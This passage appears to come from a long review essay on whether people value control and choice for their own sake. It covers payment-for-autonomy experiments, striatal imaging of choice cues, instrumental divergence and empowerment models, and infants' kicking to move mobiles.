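If people pay to decide for themselves because of a general desire for control, those who say they want control should pay more. Freundt and colleagues compared the amount people paid with five established questionnaire measures, including one of how far people believe they control their own lives and one of how much they want to be in control. None was more than negligibly associated with the amount paid. For the wish to be in control, the standardised coefficient was 0.057, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.12.

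Freundt and colleagues explain this by arguing that the questionnaires measure how much autonomy people think they have, while their own method measures a preference. That explanation fits the questionnaire about belief better than the one about wanting control. People who say they want control may be thinking of its uses, which the experiment removed by design. Self-descriptions and paid choices also generally correlate weakly, and a single task with a few pence at stake may be a noisy measure of character.

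Men paid more than women to decide about their own lotteries, and people who described themselves as risk-takers paid more than cautious people. The link with risk suggests that participants weren't paying to protect their earnings, because letting a stranger choose adds uncertainty, which cautious people should have been most eager to avoid. An earlier version of the analysis also found weak statistical evidence that people who paid more for autonomy were more opposed to pandemic restrictions on the unvaccinated.

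Larger differences appear between countries. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) found widespread preferences for choosing in large samples of the general population in nine countries, though the strength of these preferences varied starkly. Within countries, people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity had stronger preferences. Between countries, the differences were unrelated to individualism but correlated with power distance, a measure of how people see and accept hierarchy. These national differences also predicted how much firms leave decisions to their managers.

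The comparison between countries covers only nine, and Freundt and Herz call the evidence suggestive. With so few countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship with individualism. The link with firms could also run the other way, since workers whose employers let them decide things may come to like deciding. If people learn the preference from experience in this way, it would be expected to differ between countries, but they may still value choice for its own sake, as with the hockey fan's learned preference.

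People also value other people's freedom to choose. *Freedom counts* (2025), a survey experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of opportunities as spectators, with no stake in the result. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, and a large majority judged how much freedom a set offers by its size. When each option leads with certainty to a different result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options, so ranking sets by size and ranking them by empowerment give the same order. The spectators' idea of freedom was therefore fairly close to what empowerment measures. But these were judgements about what is good for other people, and a spectator who made them may have little wish for larger sets of her own.

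### When someone else would decide better

People also hand over control because another person may be more capable, as the psychologist Miller discussed in 1980. This is compatible with wanting control for its own sake, because other desires can outweigh that one. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut may still like deciding things for herself, but care more about surviving.

A person should hand over a decision if the other person would raise the expected value of the outcome by at least as much as she values deciding for herself. Among Freundt and colleagues' participants who would pay to choose, the median price was 136 points, about 10% of the lottery's value. A delegate who could be relied on to improve the result by 10% should therefore persuade half of them to hand over. Across all participants the median was 12 points, so an improvement of 1% should be enough to persuade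 half of them.

Real managers often keep decisions that others would make better, and their losses may be much larger than those in these experiments. A liking for deciding as weak as the one measured here would explain little of this behaviour, and overconfidence or concern for status would be more plausible causes. The conclusion changes if the value of deciding grows with the importance of the decision, which Freundt and colleagues leave open. A person might pay only pennies to pick her own lottery and still give up a large part of her income to run her own business, and experiments with stakes of about a pound can't show whether she would.

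## Reward circuitry and the prospect of choosing

The prices that Freundt and colleagues measured show that many people want to decide for themselves, but not whether they enjoy it. To find out, neuroscientists have studied the striatum, a structure deep in the brain whose activity rises when a person expects a reward. If the prospect of choosing raises activity there even when choosing earns nothing extra, choice itself may be rewarding. Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind the activity of nerve cells.

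### Cues that promise a choice

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, scanned volunteers' brains as they played a game for money. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether the volunteer would choose between a yellow and a blue option or have to follow the computer's choice. Both colours had the same chance of paying, so choosing did not improve the odds of winning.

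The volunteers said they liked cues that signaled a choice more than cues that did not. While they waited to choose, activity rose in a network linking the cortex with the striatum, particularly in the ventral (lower) striatum. The cues were neutral in themselves, so their appeal must have come from what followed them.

Leotti gave an evolutionary explanation for the result in the Association for Psychological Science's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions…*. She said that people who did not feel able to act effectively on their surroundings would have little incentive to face even slight challenges, so it makes sense that humans would evolve to find choice rewarding. This plausibly explains why people might desire choice, but evolution could have produced the same brain response by making people quick to learn that choosing is usually beneficial. The response would then reflect learned value.

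Because blood oxygen changes slowly, the 2011 task did not clearly separate activity that began with the cue from activity caused by the payment. In *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019) adapted the game to separate them by adding a gap of 1.5 to 4 seconds between the pick and the result. They tested 122 people, more than in the original study, with a median age of 62 and no history of major mental illness. Cues signalling a choice again raised activity in the striatum, this time in its outer part, the putamen, and also in the insula and the cingulate cortex. In a questionnaire afterwards, 93% preferred the trials on which they chose.

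The new version also changed the odds of winning, which weakens it as evidence about choice. To study learning, Romaniuk and colleagues made yellow win 80% of the time and blue 20%. On no-choice trials the computer copied the participant's picks from three trials earlier, which should have made winnings similar on both kinds of trial, but the median participant won only about 62% as many points on no-choice trials as on choice trials. The choice cue therefore signalled more points as well as a choice, and some of the 93% may have wanted the points. The researchers included each person's difference in winnings in their analysis of brain activity, but this adjusts for variation between people and does not necessarily remove an advantage that most of them shared.

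Romaniuk and colleagues also ran an analysis that treated the two cues as signals that gain value from the rewards that follow them. They found no overall difference between the choice and no-choice cues, so it is unclear whether participants learned to value the choice cue during the session. Participants who reported more depressive symptoms had a weaker response to the choice cue in the left putamen. Depression tends to reduce both pleasure and motivation, so the response could reflect either.

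### When there is money to lose

In *The value of exercising control over monetary gains and losses*, Leotti and Delgado (2014) repeated the game with monetary losses as well as gains. When volunteers stood to win, they again liked the choice cues better, and the ventral striatum again responded more to them. When they stood to lose, these differences disappeared on average. Volunteers still varied in how much they preferred choosing under the threat of loss, and this variation matched the variation in their brains' response to choice. In a second experiment with only losses, the effect of choice returned.

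Choosing between two equally risky options gives people the same control over the colour whether they can win or lose. If they valued that control by a fixed amount, the choice cues should have kept their advantage under loss, but the advantage disappeared. The second experiment counts against the explanation that people dislike feeling responsible for a loss, because the volunteers were just as responsible when losses came without gains.

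A better explanation is that people judge the cues against one another. If some trials offer winnings, any cue for a possible loss is unwelcome, and being able to choose does little to improve it. If every trial threatens a loss, keeping one's money is the best result available, and the difference between choosing and following the computer may become noticeable again. This is compatible with people wanting choice for its own sake, provided that desire is weak compared with their desire for money. But the effect of choice may not always return when every trial threatens a loss. Mittelstädt and colleagues found that free choice no longer affected how people responded to results when participants lost points instead of winning them.

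When volunteers faced losses, the match between their striatal responses and their preference for choosing is more informative than the average responses. If the striatum were responding only to the prospect of a decision, volunteers who liked choosing and those who did not should have had similar responses, since both faced the same decision.

### Learning more from one's own successes

People may also come to prefer what they have chosen because they learn about it differently. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, proposed that unexpectedly good results affect learning more after a free choice than after a forced one. This could lead people to prefer chosen options even if they do not enjoy choosing itself.

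Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, point out a weakness in earlier evidence that people overrate what they have chosen. Someone who picks one of two items she had rated equally may have liked it slightly more all along, and only realized this when she had to decide.

Cockburn and colleagues avoided the problem by matching every free choice with a forced copy. According to Brown University (2014), 80 people learned about arbitrary Japanese characters, each of which won or lost a point, with odds of winning that ranged from 20% to 80% across characters. Six characters appeared in pairs, and the participant picked one from each pair. Another six also appeared in pairs, but the computer marked the one to take. The forced trials exactly repeated the participant's free ones, so someone who simply averaged the results would have reached the same estimate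 for a free character and its forced counterpart.

Participants then saw the characters in new pairs and had to pick the one more likely to win. When a free character appeared with its forced twin, they tended to pick the free one if both had won more often than they had lost, but had no clear preference if both had lost more often. Because everyone was free to pick in this test and the instructions were about odds, the result is evidence that choosing had biased what people learned about the characters, rather than evidence that they liked to choose.

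After an unexpected reward, cells in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain, release the chemical messenger dopamine into the striatum. The dopamine strengthens connections in a "go" pathway, which promotes an action, and weakens them in a "no-go" pathway, which holds it back. But dopamine spreads widely, and only the connections that produced the successful action should change. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that another part of the substantia nigra detects when the striatum has settled on an action and lifts inhibition of the dopamine cells. A reward that follows the person's own pick would then produce a larger signal than the same reward after the computer's pick. The preference for chosen things would be a by-product of this system for crediting the right connections.

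A simplified version shows how equal pay can lead to unequal estimates. It takes the learning rule from Munuera and colleagues' model, drops the bonus for choosing, and multiplies each change in the estimate Q by a factor k:

Q ← Q + αk(r − Q).

The result r is now 1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The factor k is greater than 1 when a free choice turns out better than the person expected, and equals 1 on all other trials. If the character wins with probability p, her estimate settles, on average, where the upward and downward steps balance:

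kp(1 − Q) = (1 − p)(1 + Q),

which gives

Q = (kp − (1 − p)) / (kp + (1 − p)).

With k = 1 this is 2p − 1, the true average. With k = 1.5, a character that wins 60% of the time settles at 0.38 instead of 0.2, and one that wins 80% of the time settles at 0.71 instead of 0.6. The gap is smaller for the better character because its wins are less surprising.

This version wrongly predicts that people would also favour freely chosen characters among those that usually lose, because it values a freely chosen character that wins only 20% of the time at −0.45 instead of −0.6. Cockburn and colleagues' full model, which learns separately in the go and no-go pathways, correctly predicts no bias among these characters.

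The gap between free and forced characters also varied with a gene called DARPP-32, which affects how strongly cells in the striatum change in response to dopamine. In people with one version of the gene, the bias towards free characters was strongest for those that won 80% of the time, while in the others it was strongest for those that won 60% of the time. The full model reproduced this difference when Cockburn and colleagues varied the balance between learning in the two pathways. The gene result links the bias to learning in the striatum, but Niv and colleagues note that the two groups probably did not differ in how much free choice boosts learning, so the result does little to explain how the boost works. The result also needs replication, because it is an association with a single gene in 80 people.

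Niv and colleagues add that the boost may not come from dopamine. People may pay more attention when they earn a reward by choosing well than when they only follow instructions, and better attention could strengthen learning in the same way. Random fluctuations in how valuable an option seems could also contribute, because a person tends to pick an option when it happens to seem good. But if that were the explanation, the bias would be strongest for options that start with a low value, and Cockburn and colleagues found it only for good ones.

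Biased learning could also create a preference for choosing itself. If learners update more from wins after free choices than from wins after forced ones, a cue that precedes free choices will come to seem more valuable. In the simplified model with k = 1.5, free trials that are rewarded half of the time seem to be rewarded 60% of the time. This may be how Leotti and Delgado's cues became appealing.

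The results of Munuera and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Their subjects estimated the odds of free and forced pictures about equally well, and they still preferred to choose when the reward was certain. In the simplified model, the free and forced estimates both settle at 1 when p is 1, so the advantage of choosing should fade. The full model might avoid this because, as *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* explains, models of this kind learn directly how to act as well as what actions are worth. If early surprises strengthened a tendency to act, that tendency could persist after the surprises ended.

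Romaniuk and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the proposed boost. If free choice amplifies the effect of good results in particular, the difference in brain activity between participants' own picks and the computer's should be largest after wins. When participants learned the result, activity in the substantia nigra and part of the striatum was higher after their own picks than after the computer's. However, Romaniuk and colleagues found that the effect of winning depended on who had picked only in the right frontal cortex, where activity rose when a participant's own pick failed to win. This is weak evidence against the model, because scanners measure activity in the small nuclei of the midbrain poorly.

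*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* proposes a loop in which people start with some attraction to choice, and good results that follow their own actions then reinforce it. If so, a striatal response to choice cues would reflect both the initial attraction and the learning, and the two would be hard to separate in an experiment on adults.

### More options or better ones

Choice often improves what a person gets, so people can seem to value choosing for its own sake when they value only the better result. In 2013, Fujiwara and colleagues investigated whether the striatum responds separately to having more choices and to the value of the options. *A common mechanism underlying choices influence on preference and memory* (2020) reports that they found people would give up money to have more choices, and that the brain showed a graded response to choice.

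The difficulty is that a longer menu is more likely to contain something good. Suppose each item is worth between £0 and £10 to a person, with every value equally likely. The best of n items is then worth £10 × n/(n + 1) on average, which is £5 for one item, £6.67 for two, £8 for four and £8.89 for eight. A person who cared only about the item she received would pay for longer menus, and her striatum should respond more to them.

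If someone wanted empowerment, their response would rise by the same amount with each doubling of the menu, because each doubling adds 1 bit. The value of the best item rises by less each time, first by £1.67, then £1.33, then 89p. A response that rises in equal steps would therefore be evidence for a taste for control, and one that levels off would suggest an interest in the items. The two curves are hard to tell apart when menus are short. A better test would fill each menu with items that the person likes equally, as Freundt and colleagues did with lotteries.

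The expected response did not appear in an experiment that made the options similar in value. *Reward Sensitivity Enhances Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Activation during Free Choice* (2016) reports scans of 33 people who had learned that some colours earned points and others earned information, both of which helped them win money later. On free trials they chose between points and information. On forced trials both colours were of the same type, so they still picked a colour but could not choose the type. Response times were almost identical on the two kinds of trial, which suggests they were similarly difficult. People who said they took more pleasure in rewards had more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex during free trials, but the researchers found no such link in the striatum.

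The researchers suggest that people may value choice because they believe it gives them access to the best option, and that the striatum may not have distinguished free from forced trials because both had similar value. But their scans covered the moment of picking, while Leotti and Delgado's covered the wait before it. A person could look forward to choosing and get no further reward from doing it. Participants also still made a pick in the forced trials, which would have reduced the difference between the conditions for anyone who simply liked picking.

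### What striatal activity can reveal

Many things raise activity in the striatum, so an active striatum is only moderate evidence that something is rewarding. Suppose that before the scan there is a 50% chance that choice is rewarding, and that the striatum responds to 80% of rewarding things and 40% of things that are merely exciting. By Bayes' rule, a response raises the probability that choice is rewarding to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion depends on how often the striatum responds to things that are not rewarding, which the choice experiments did not measure.

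The location of the response affects how much researchers can infer from it. In an fMRI experiment that compared motivation and expected reward, activity in the caudate and putamen rose with motivation, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose with expected reward. Consistent with this, caudate and putamen activity was associated with participants' ratings of arousal, and accumbens activity was associated more with their ratings of liking.

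These regional differences affect how to interpret the replication by Romaniuk and colleagues. They place the response to choice cues in the ventral striatum, but its peaks were in the putamen, where activity may reflect how alert or motivated a person is. Participants who saw a choice cue knew they would soon have to make a decision, whereas after the other cue they only had to follow instructions. They could have been more alert after the choice cue without finding choice pleasant. Leotti and Delgado's response in the ventral striatum is better evidence of reward, and their volunteers also said they liked the choice cues, which makes excitement a much weaker rival explanation.

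Even a reward response doesn't show whether a person expects to enjoy choosing or only wants to choose. *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes a general shift away from the view that dopamine produces pleasure, and most researchers now connect it more with motivation and learning. In another imaging experiment, activity in the ventral striatum reflected wanting when people judged how much they wanted something, and liking when they judged how much they liked it. Wanting is more relevant to whether people have a final desire for control, since a person can want something for itself without expecting pleasure from it.

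Another experiment tested control more directly than the choice tasks did. Thirty-six volunteers played four versions of a stopwatch game, which differed in whether players felt they were controlling the watch and whether they could see the result. The ventral striatum and midbrain responded only when players' actions affected the result. When players could later choose a version freely, they also preferred the one in which their actions affected the result. A desire for control would explain both findings, but so would an ordinary liking for games, because the task isn't really a game if players can't affect the result.

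A reward response also doesn't show whether a person wants something for itself or as a means to something else. Activity in the striatum rises in response to beautiful faces and pictures of high-calorie food, but also to money, the standard example of something people want for what it can buy. The response to choice cues could likewise arise because choosing has led to better outcomes throughout a person's life. Some philosophers hold that desires are states of the reward system. If they are right, the scans are stronger evidence, but they would still need to show which desires depend on other desires.

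## Does the preference survive when choosing changes nothing?

If people like choosing only because it usually gets them something, they should like it less when it gets them less. Several psychologists have tested this by varying how much a person's action determines what happens next. In most of the experiments described so far, the subject's choice didn't affect her earnings but still decided something, such as which picture she saw or which box opened.

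### How different two actions are

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, point out that having two actions gives a person no power over events if both have the same results. A thirsty customer gains nothing from the second button on a vending machine if both buttons deliver crisps. Instrumental divergence puts a number on the difference between actions. If two actions lead to an outcome o with probabilities P₁(o) and P₂(o), and P*(o) is the average of the two, the divergence is

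ID = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o)/P*(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o)/P*(o)].

Each half measures how far one action's outcomes depart from the average. The divergence is 0 bits when the actions have the same odds of each outcome and 1 bit when they have no outcome in common. It also counts as 0 when someone else picks the action, because the person then can't use the difference between the actions.

For two equally likely actions, divergence is the same quantity as mutual information. Written out as a sum, the mutual information between an action A and an outcome O is

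I(A; O) = Σ p(a) Σ P(o|a) log₂[P(o|a)/P(o)],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over outcomes. If a person takes each action half of the time, p(a) is ½ and the overall probability P(o) is the average P*(o). Substituting these gives the formula for divergence, term by term.

For example, two slot machines might pay out in coloured tokens. One gives a green token 70% of the time, the other gives a blue token 70% of the time, and both give a red token the other 30%. If a player uses each machine equally often, green and blue each come up 35% of the time and red 30%. The sum for the green machine is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3), or 0.7 bits. The sum for the blue machine is the same, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. An onlooker could identify the machine from a green or blue token but would learn nothing about it from a red one.

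Empowerment is the largest mutual information any pattern of action could produce, so it is never less than the divergence. The two measures are equal for these machines because each machine is a mirror image of the other. They differ slightly when the actions lack this symmetry. For example, pressing a lever that gives food half the time, compared with not pressing, has a divergence of 0.31 bits and an empowerment of 0.32 bits. Mistry and Liljeholm count a token's colour as the outcome, not its worth, because worth changes from day to day.

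### Gambling rooms

Mistry and Liljeholm had 24 students play four such machines, two of each kind, for imaginary money. In each round, a student picked one of two "rooms" and then played six times, using either of the room's two machines each time. Mixed rooms had one machine of each kind and a divergence of 0.7 bits, while matched rooms had two machines of the same kind and a divergence of 0. In most rounds, green and blue tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1, so every machine paid $1.70 on average.

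The students picked the mixed room significantly more often than chance when pay was equal, and their average winnings in the two kinds of room were nearly identical ($10.84 and $10.72). But they had a practical reason to pick it, because the value of the tokens changed about every fourth round, always after they had committed to a room. After some of these changes, one kind of machine paid an average of $2.30 and the other $1.60. A student in a mixed room could switch to the better machine, while one in a matched room could not. For a student who could not predict which kind would pay more, the mixed room was worth an average of 35 cents more per play after such a change. Mistry and Liljeholm concede that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had stayed fixed.

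Some rounds began with one matched room paying $2.30 a play and the mixed room paying an average of $1.95. That average is for a student who uses both machines equally, and one who kept to the better machine would have made $2.30 in the mixed room too. The students picked the two rooms about equally often in these rounds. Mistry and Liljeholm take this as a sign that they gave up money for control. But the mixed room offered the same money and more control, so the lack of a clear preference for it is mild evidence against a taste for control.

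A mixed room also produces tokens of three colours and a matched room only two, so the students might have wanted variety. To check, Mistry and Liljeholm ran a second experiment with 24 students, in which a computer always played one of the two rooms. It alternated between the machines, which produced at least as much variety but gave the student no control. The students favoured the mixed room more when they could play it themselves than when the computer played it. They also preferred playing to watching more strongly when both rooms were mixed than when both were matched.

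The matched rooms come closest to the case where choosing changes nothing. Both machines had the same odds, so the student's choice between them didn't affect which tokens they were likely to get. Mistry and Liljeholm describe the preference for playing as significantly reduced there, so a weaker preference may have remained. When students chose between a matched room that they could play and a mixed room that the computer would play, they split evenly. Someone who likes choosing even when it has no effect should have gone to the matched room. The students may have had no such liking, or the appeal of a third colour in the mixed room may have cancelled it, and an experiment with 24 people can't easily tell the two apart.

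### Treating control like money

Norton and Liljeholm (2020), in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, repeated the task with real money and a brain scanner. They analysed data from 26 students, each of whom received her winnings from one random round, up to $15. In their model, a student values a room at

expected money + w × ID,

where w is the weight she puts on divergence. They called divergence a "reward surrogate", meaning that the student treats it as if it were money. The model competed with one that counted only money and with another that also took account of how reliably each student picked the better machine.

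In rounds where at least one room offered real control, the divergence model fit the students' choices best. On a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better, it averaged 18.7, compared with 22.3 for the money model and 21.1 for the model that allowed for skill. Where neither room offered control, the money model fit slightly better, with 35.2 against 36.3 for the divergence model.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracks how much people value goods as different as food, money and clothes, also followed the combined value of money and control, but only in rounds with real control. This suggests that the brain may put control and money on a common scale, although the evidence that the combined value explained this activity better than the skill model did was borderline (p = 0.051). The striatum responded to the money students won but did not significantly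 track the combined value of the rooms. Choice cues did raise activity in the striatum in Leotti and Delgado's experiments, perhaps because volunteers there were waiting to make a choice rather than comparing two places in which to make one.

None of these models accounted for future changes in token values. The two without divergence calculated a room's value from the most recent token values, although students regularly saw these change after entering a room. A student who expected such changes would have favoured mixed rooms for the money, and only the divergence term could capture the effect of that expectation. The term's success therefore doesn't show that students valued control apart from what they could do with it. Norton and Liljeholm acknowledge that the appeal of divergence could be learned through experience.

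### Planning for values that change

In *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, Liljeholm (2022) compared a model that includes foresight with one that treats control as a surrogate reward. In each of 48 rounds, 120 participants recruited online picked one of two rooms and then played four times in it. As before, they played some rooms themselves, while in others the computer alternated between the machines. Pie charts showed each machine's odds of giving red, green and blue tokens. The tokens' values changed every round and appeared only after a participant had picked a room, so participants could not know which colour to aim for when they chose. They received $5 plus up to $7 of their winnings from three random rounds.

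Liljeholm used the same formula to measure the difference between a room's machines, but also applied it to the computer's rooms and called the result distance. The distances were 0, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.20 nats, or 0, 0.06, 0.22 and 0.29 bits. The room with the largest distance therefore offered less than half the control in Mistry and Liljeholm's mixed rooms.

Liljeholm fitted three models to each participant's choices of room:

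V = E + γP

V = E + γP + λDP

V = E + γP + F

E is the money the participant expects from experience of the room, and P is 1 if she plays the room herself and 0 if the computer does. γ is the bonus she adds for playing herself. In the second formula, D is the distance and λ is the weight she puts on it, which makes control a reward surrogate. In the third, a planner computes F by working out what the better of the two machines would pay for each possible set of token values and averaging over all the sets. In the computer's rooms F is 0, because possible gains and losses cancel out.

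Divergence and planning usually favour the same rooms, but by different amounts. Suppose each colour is equally likely to be worth any whole number of dollars from −3 to 3. A player with two identical machines breaks even on average. If one machine always gives red and the other always gives blue, she can pick whichever colour is worth more and average $1.14 a play.

| Machines in the room | Divergence | Planned value per play |
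|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 bits | $0 |
| Red 60%, blue 40%; red 40%, blue 60% | 0.03 bits | $0.23 |
| Green 70%, red 30%; blue 70%, red 30% | 0.7 bits | $0.80 |
| Always red; always blue | 1 bit | $1.14 |

In these examples, planned value falls in proportion to the difference in the odds, but divergence falls much faster when the difference is small. The second pair has only 3% of the divergence of the last pair but 20% of its planned value. A planner should therefore care a good deal about even a small difference between the machines. Liljeholm gives the example of a room where only one machine ever produces red. The divergence between the machines is low, but if red turns out to carry a loss, the player can avoid it completely by choosing the other machine.

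The planning model described the participants' choices better than the other two. In simulations, gamblers who planned earned the most, followed by those who valued distance, then those who did neither. When participants played both rooms themselves, they picked the one with the greater distance 58% of the time, compared with 54% when the computer played both. The preference for more distance was also stronger when both rooms had low distance than when both had high distance, as the planning model predicts. Liljeholm concludes that people use distance to help them plan and don't find it rewarding in itself.

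### How far the planning result goes

All three models include the bonus γ, so comparing them can help explain only why people prefer rooms whose machines differ, not why they like to play for themselves. Planning gives people a reason to play for themselves when the machines differ but not when they are identical, whereas γ adds value in both cases. Fitting a planning model without γ could have shown whether foresight alone accounts for the preference for self-play, but Liljeholm did not fit one. No round offered two rooms with the same distance, so no participant had to choose between playing a pair of identical machines herself and letting the computer play another such pair.

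The effect on behaviour was small. Each participant made 12 choices between two rooms she would play herself and 12 between two rooms the computer would play. On average, participants picked the greater distance in about 7 of the 12 choices (58%) when they would play and about 6.5 (54%) when the computer would, so real control changed behaviour by about half a choice. The 54% also suggests that some of the liking for distance has nothing to do with control, since distance was no use when the computer played.

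Participants avoided rooms with identical machines whether they or the computer would play them, which neither the planning model nor the divergence model predicted. Liljeholm suggests that the tokens in those rooms were slightly less predictable, or that people disliked seeing two identical machines. This avoidance weakens the test that favoured planning, because the low-distance comparison included a room with identical machines, and people may have picked the other room to avoid those machines rather than a costly colour. The stronger preference at low distances was significant when participants would play the higher-distance room themselves (p = 0.018) but not when the computer would (p = 0.188), which does not show that the two conditions differ.

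The evidence that nobody values control as a reward is also weaker than planning's large margin over the divergence model suggests. Liljeholm's measure of fit penalises a model for each number it adjusts to the individual, and the divergence model adjusts one more than the others, the weight λ. When λ is 0, the divergence model is the same as the simplest model, so it should fit nobody's choices worse and can lose to the simplest model only through the penalty. Planning beat the divergence model by a very uniform margin across people (a standardised difference of 2.07) but beat the simplest model by a much less consistent one (0.41). That is what one would expect if λ improved the fit very little and the penalty was the same for every participant. Planning still describes the choices more simply than the divergence model does.

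Participants who reported more unusual experiences, such as odd perceptions, were less keen to play for themselves (r = −0.34). They also more often picked rooms where the computer played and the machines were identical. Liljeholm suggests that these people feel in control even where they have none, which makes such rooms more attractive to them. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, because someone who clicks at random will report more strange experiences than most people and will also pick unpopular rooms more often.

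### When actions stop determining outcomes

In 2024, Devine, da Silva Castanheira, Fleming and Otto reported two experiments, with 100 people in each, that varied the mutual information between participants' choices and their outcomes. Participants could decide whether to make a choice. They showed a marked preference for choosing, but it weakened when their actions no longer determined the outcome. Devine and colleagues conclude that people like choosing partly because they assume it is useful, and that its value is not purely intrinsic.

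The preference was reportedly weakened but not abolished. What remained may be a liking for choice itself, or value learned from a lifetime of useful choices.

The weakening can also be interpreted in two ways. Reducing the mutual information between action and outcome makes choosing less useful, but it also reduces control. A person who wanted control for its own sake would lose interest in a choice that controlled nothing, just as someone who wanted only the reward would. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that people value only the bare act of choosing, but not against the idea that they want control for its own sake.

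By contrast, Munuera and colleagues found no significant decline when their computer swapped some of the pictures that subjects had selected. Different stakes may explain much of this. In Munuera's study, the pictures all paid equally often, so a swap never lowered a subject's chance of being paid. Devine and colleagues weakened the link between choice and the eventual outcome, and if participants cared about that outcome, they lost a practical reason to choose.

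Munuera's computer also left most selections alone, so even at the highest rate of swaps, subjects got the picture they pressed for 70% of the time. Pressing for one picture instead of the other raises the chance of getting it by 100 percentage points when there are no swaps, by 70 points when swaps occur on 15% of trials, and by 40 points when they occur on 30%. If the bonus for choosing shrank in proportion to these figures, the preference would fall from 69% to 64% and then to 58%. If it shrank in proportion to control measured in bits, the preference would fall to 58% and then to 52%. The observed figures of 67% and 64% are closer to the first prediction. People may judge control by how often their actions work, which would make the same loss of control seem smaller than it does in bits.

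Sample size may matter too, since an estimate from 100 people has a margin of error about 40% smaller than one from Munuera's 36, other things being equal. The two results may also differ only in the size of the effect, not its direction, because swaps made Munuera's subjects less willing to return to choosing after a forced trial.

Munuera and colleagues say that instrumental divergence could not explain the preference because it was equal in the two branches of their task. That is right if the outcome is the reward, but Liljeholm's emphasis on what people see would imply that the outcome is the picture. In that case, the block without swaps gave subjects complete control over something worthless, and they still chose to have that control on 69% of trials.

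Planning for future values can explain that 69% only if subjects expected the pictures to become worth different amounts. A version of Liljeholm's rooms could test this by making every token worth the same fixed amount and telling participants so. Planning would then be pointless, so someone who wanted control only because it is useful should be indifferent between identical machines and different ones. Someone who wanted control over what she sees for its own sake should still pick the different machines, but only if she can play them herself. Someone who simply likes pressing a button of her choice should want to play for herself even when the machines are identical.

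## Infants, children and adults who seek control while exploring

The people who preferred Liljeholm's rooms with real control seem to have done so partly because they planned ahead. Babies of two or three months presumably plan very little, and they have had almost no time to learn that control is useful. If they seek control anyway, the reason is probably neither planning nor long experience of its benefits.

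### Kicking to move a mobile

In 1969, Rovee and Rovee tied a ribbon from each baby's foot to the mobile over the cot, so that each kick shook the mobile. The babies tripled their rate of kicking within five minutes, according to Kelso and Fuchs (2016). Harder kicks should also have swung the mobile further and knocked its wooden figures together more loudly, although nobody measured the mobile's movement.

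McKirdy and Rovee (1978), in *The efficacy of auditory and visual conjugate reinforcers in infant conditioning*, gave 27 three-month-olds the sight of a moving mobile, its sound, or both. All three increased kicking equally when they depended on the baby's kicks, and none had an effect when they came regardless of kicking. This suggests that the babies didn't kick more simply because the mobile excited them. Watson and Ramey made a similar comparison in 1972, with babies who were eight weeks old at the start and spent ten minutes a day under a mobile for two weeks. Some babies could turn the mobile by pressing their heads on a pillow, some had a mobile that turned by itself, and some had one that stayed still. Only the babies who could control the mobile came to press more.

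These comparisons rule out excitement, but they don't show that the babies wanted control. A baby who wanted only to see the mobile move would also kick when kicking worked and stop when the mobile turned by itself, because kicking would then gain her nothing. The experiments are good evidence that babies notice what depends on their own actions, and Bahrick and Watson (1985) cite several others that found the same at two and three months.

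Some findings that Yiu and colleagues review are harder to explain by a liking for movement. Watson reported in 1972 that babies smiled and cooed when their actions consistently produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. Babies also kept kicking or turning their heads to control a mobile or lights after they had stopped watching them, except for a brief glance to check that the action had worked. Rovee-Collier concluded in 1979 that the reward seemed to have become control itself rather than its particular consequences.

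A baby who has stopped looking at a mobile can still hear it, and McKirdy and Rovee's babies kicked as readily for sound as for movement. Sound doesn't explain why babies kept turning on lights they no longer watched, though habit might. Babies may smile at a responsive mobile because it seems like company, since most things that respond to them are people.

In a 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, and observed the effects of both. Yiu and colleagues interpret this as empowerment seeking, because a baby who lies still has less movement to enjoy. But alternating does not change a baby's empowerment. If she can start and stop the mobile, she has 1 bit of empowerment even if she kicks constantly. Alternating raises only the mutual information between what she actually does and how the mobile moves. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) makes a similar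 distinction between potential and effective empowerment. Alternating is also the best way to find out whether kicking moves the mobile, since a baby who never stops can't tell her own effects from those of a motor. Sloan's babies may therefore have been curious about the mobile without wanting control over it.

In *Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy*, Watson, Hayes and Vietze describe an eight-month-old girl who had developed only as far as a six-week-old. She learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pressure-sensitive pillow, and around the same time she smiled at the mobile and at her mother for the first time. This is a single case without a comparison, so the extra stimulation may have helped her as much as her control over it.

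A more direct test would offer babies two mobiles that move equally often, only one of which responds to them. Experimenters have not always found a preference of this kind in infants and preschool children. The children may have been unable to tell the two kinds of event apart, or to switch between them, so these results are weak evidence against a desire for control. But they leave smiling, and kicking without looking, as the main evidence for such a desire in infants.

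### Keys that produce a flash

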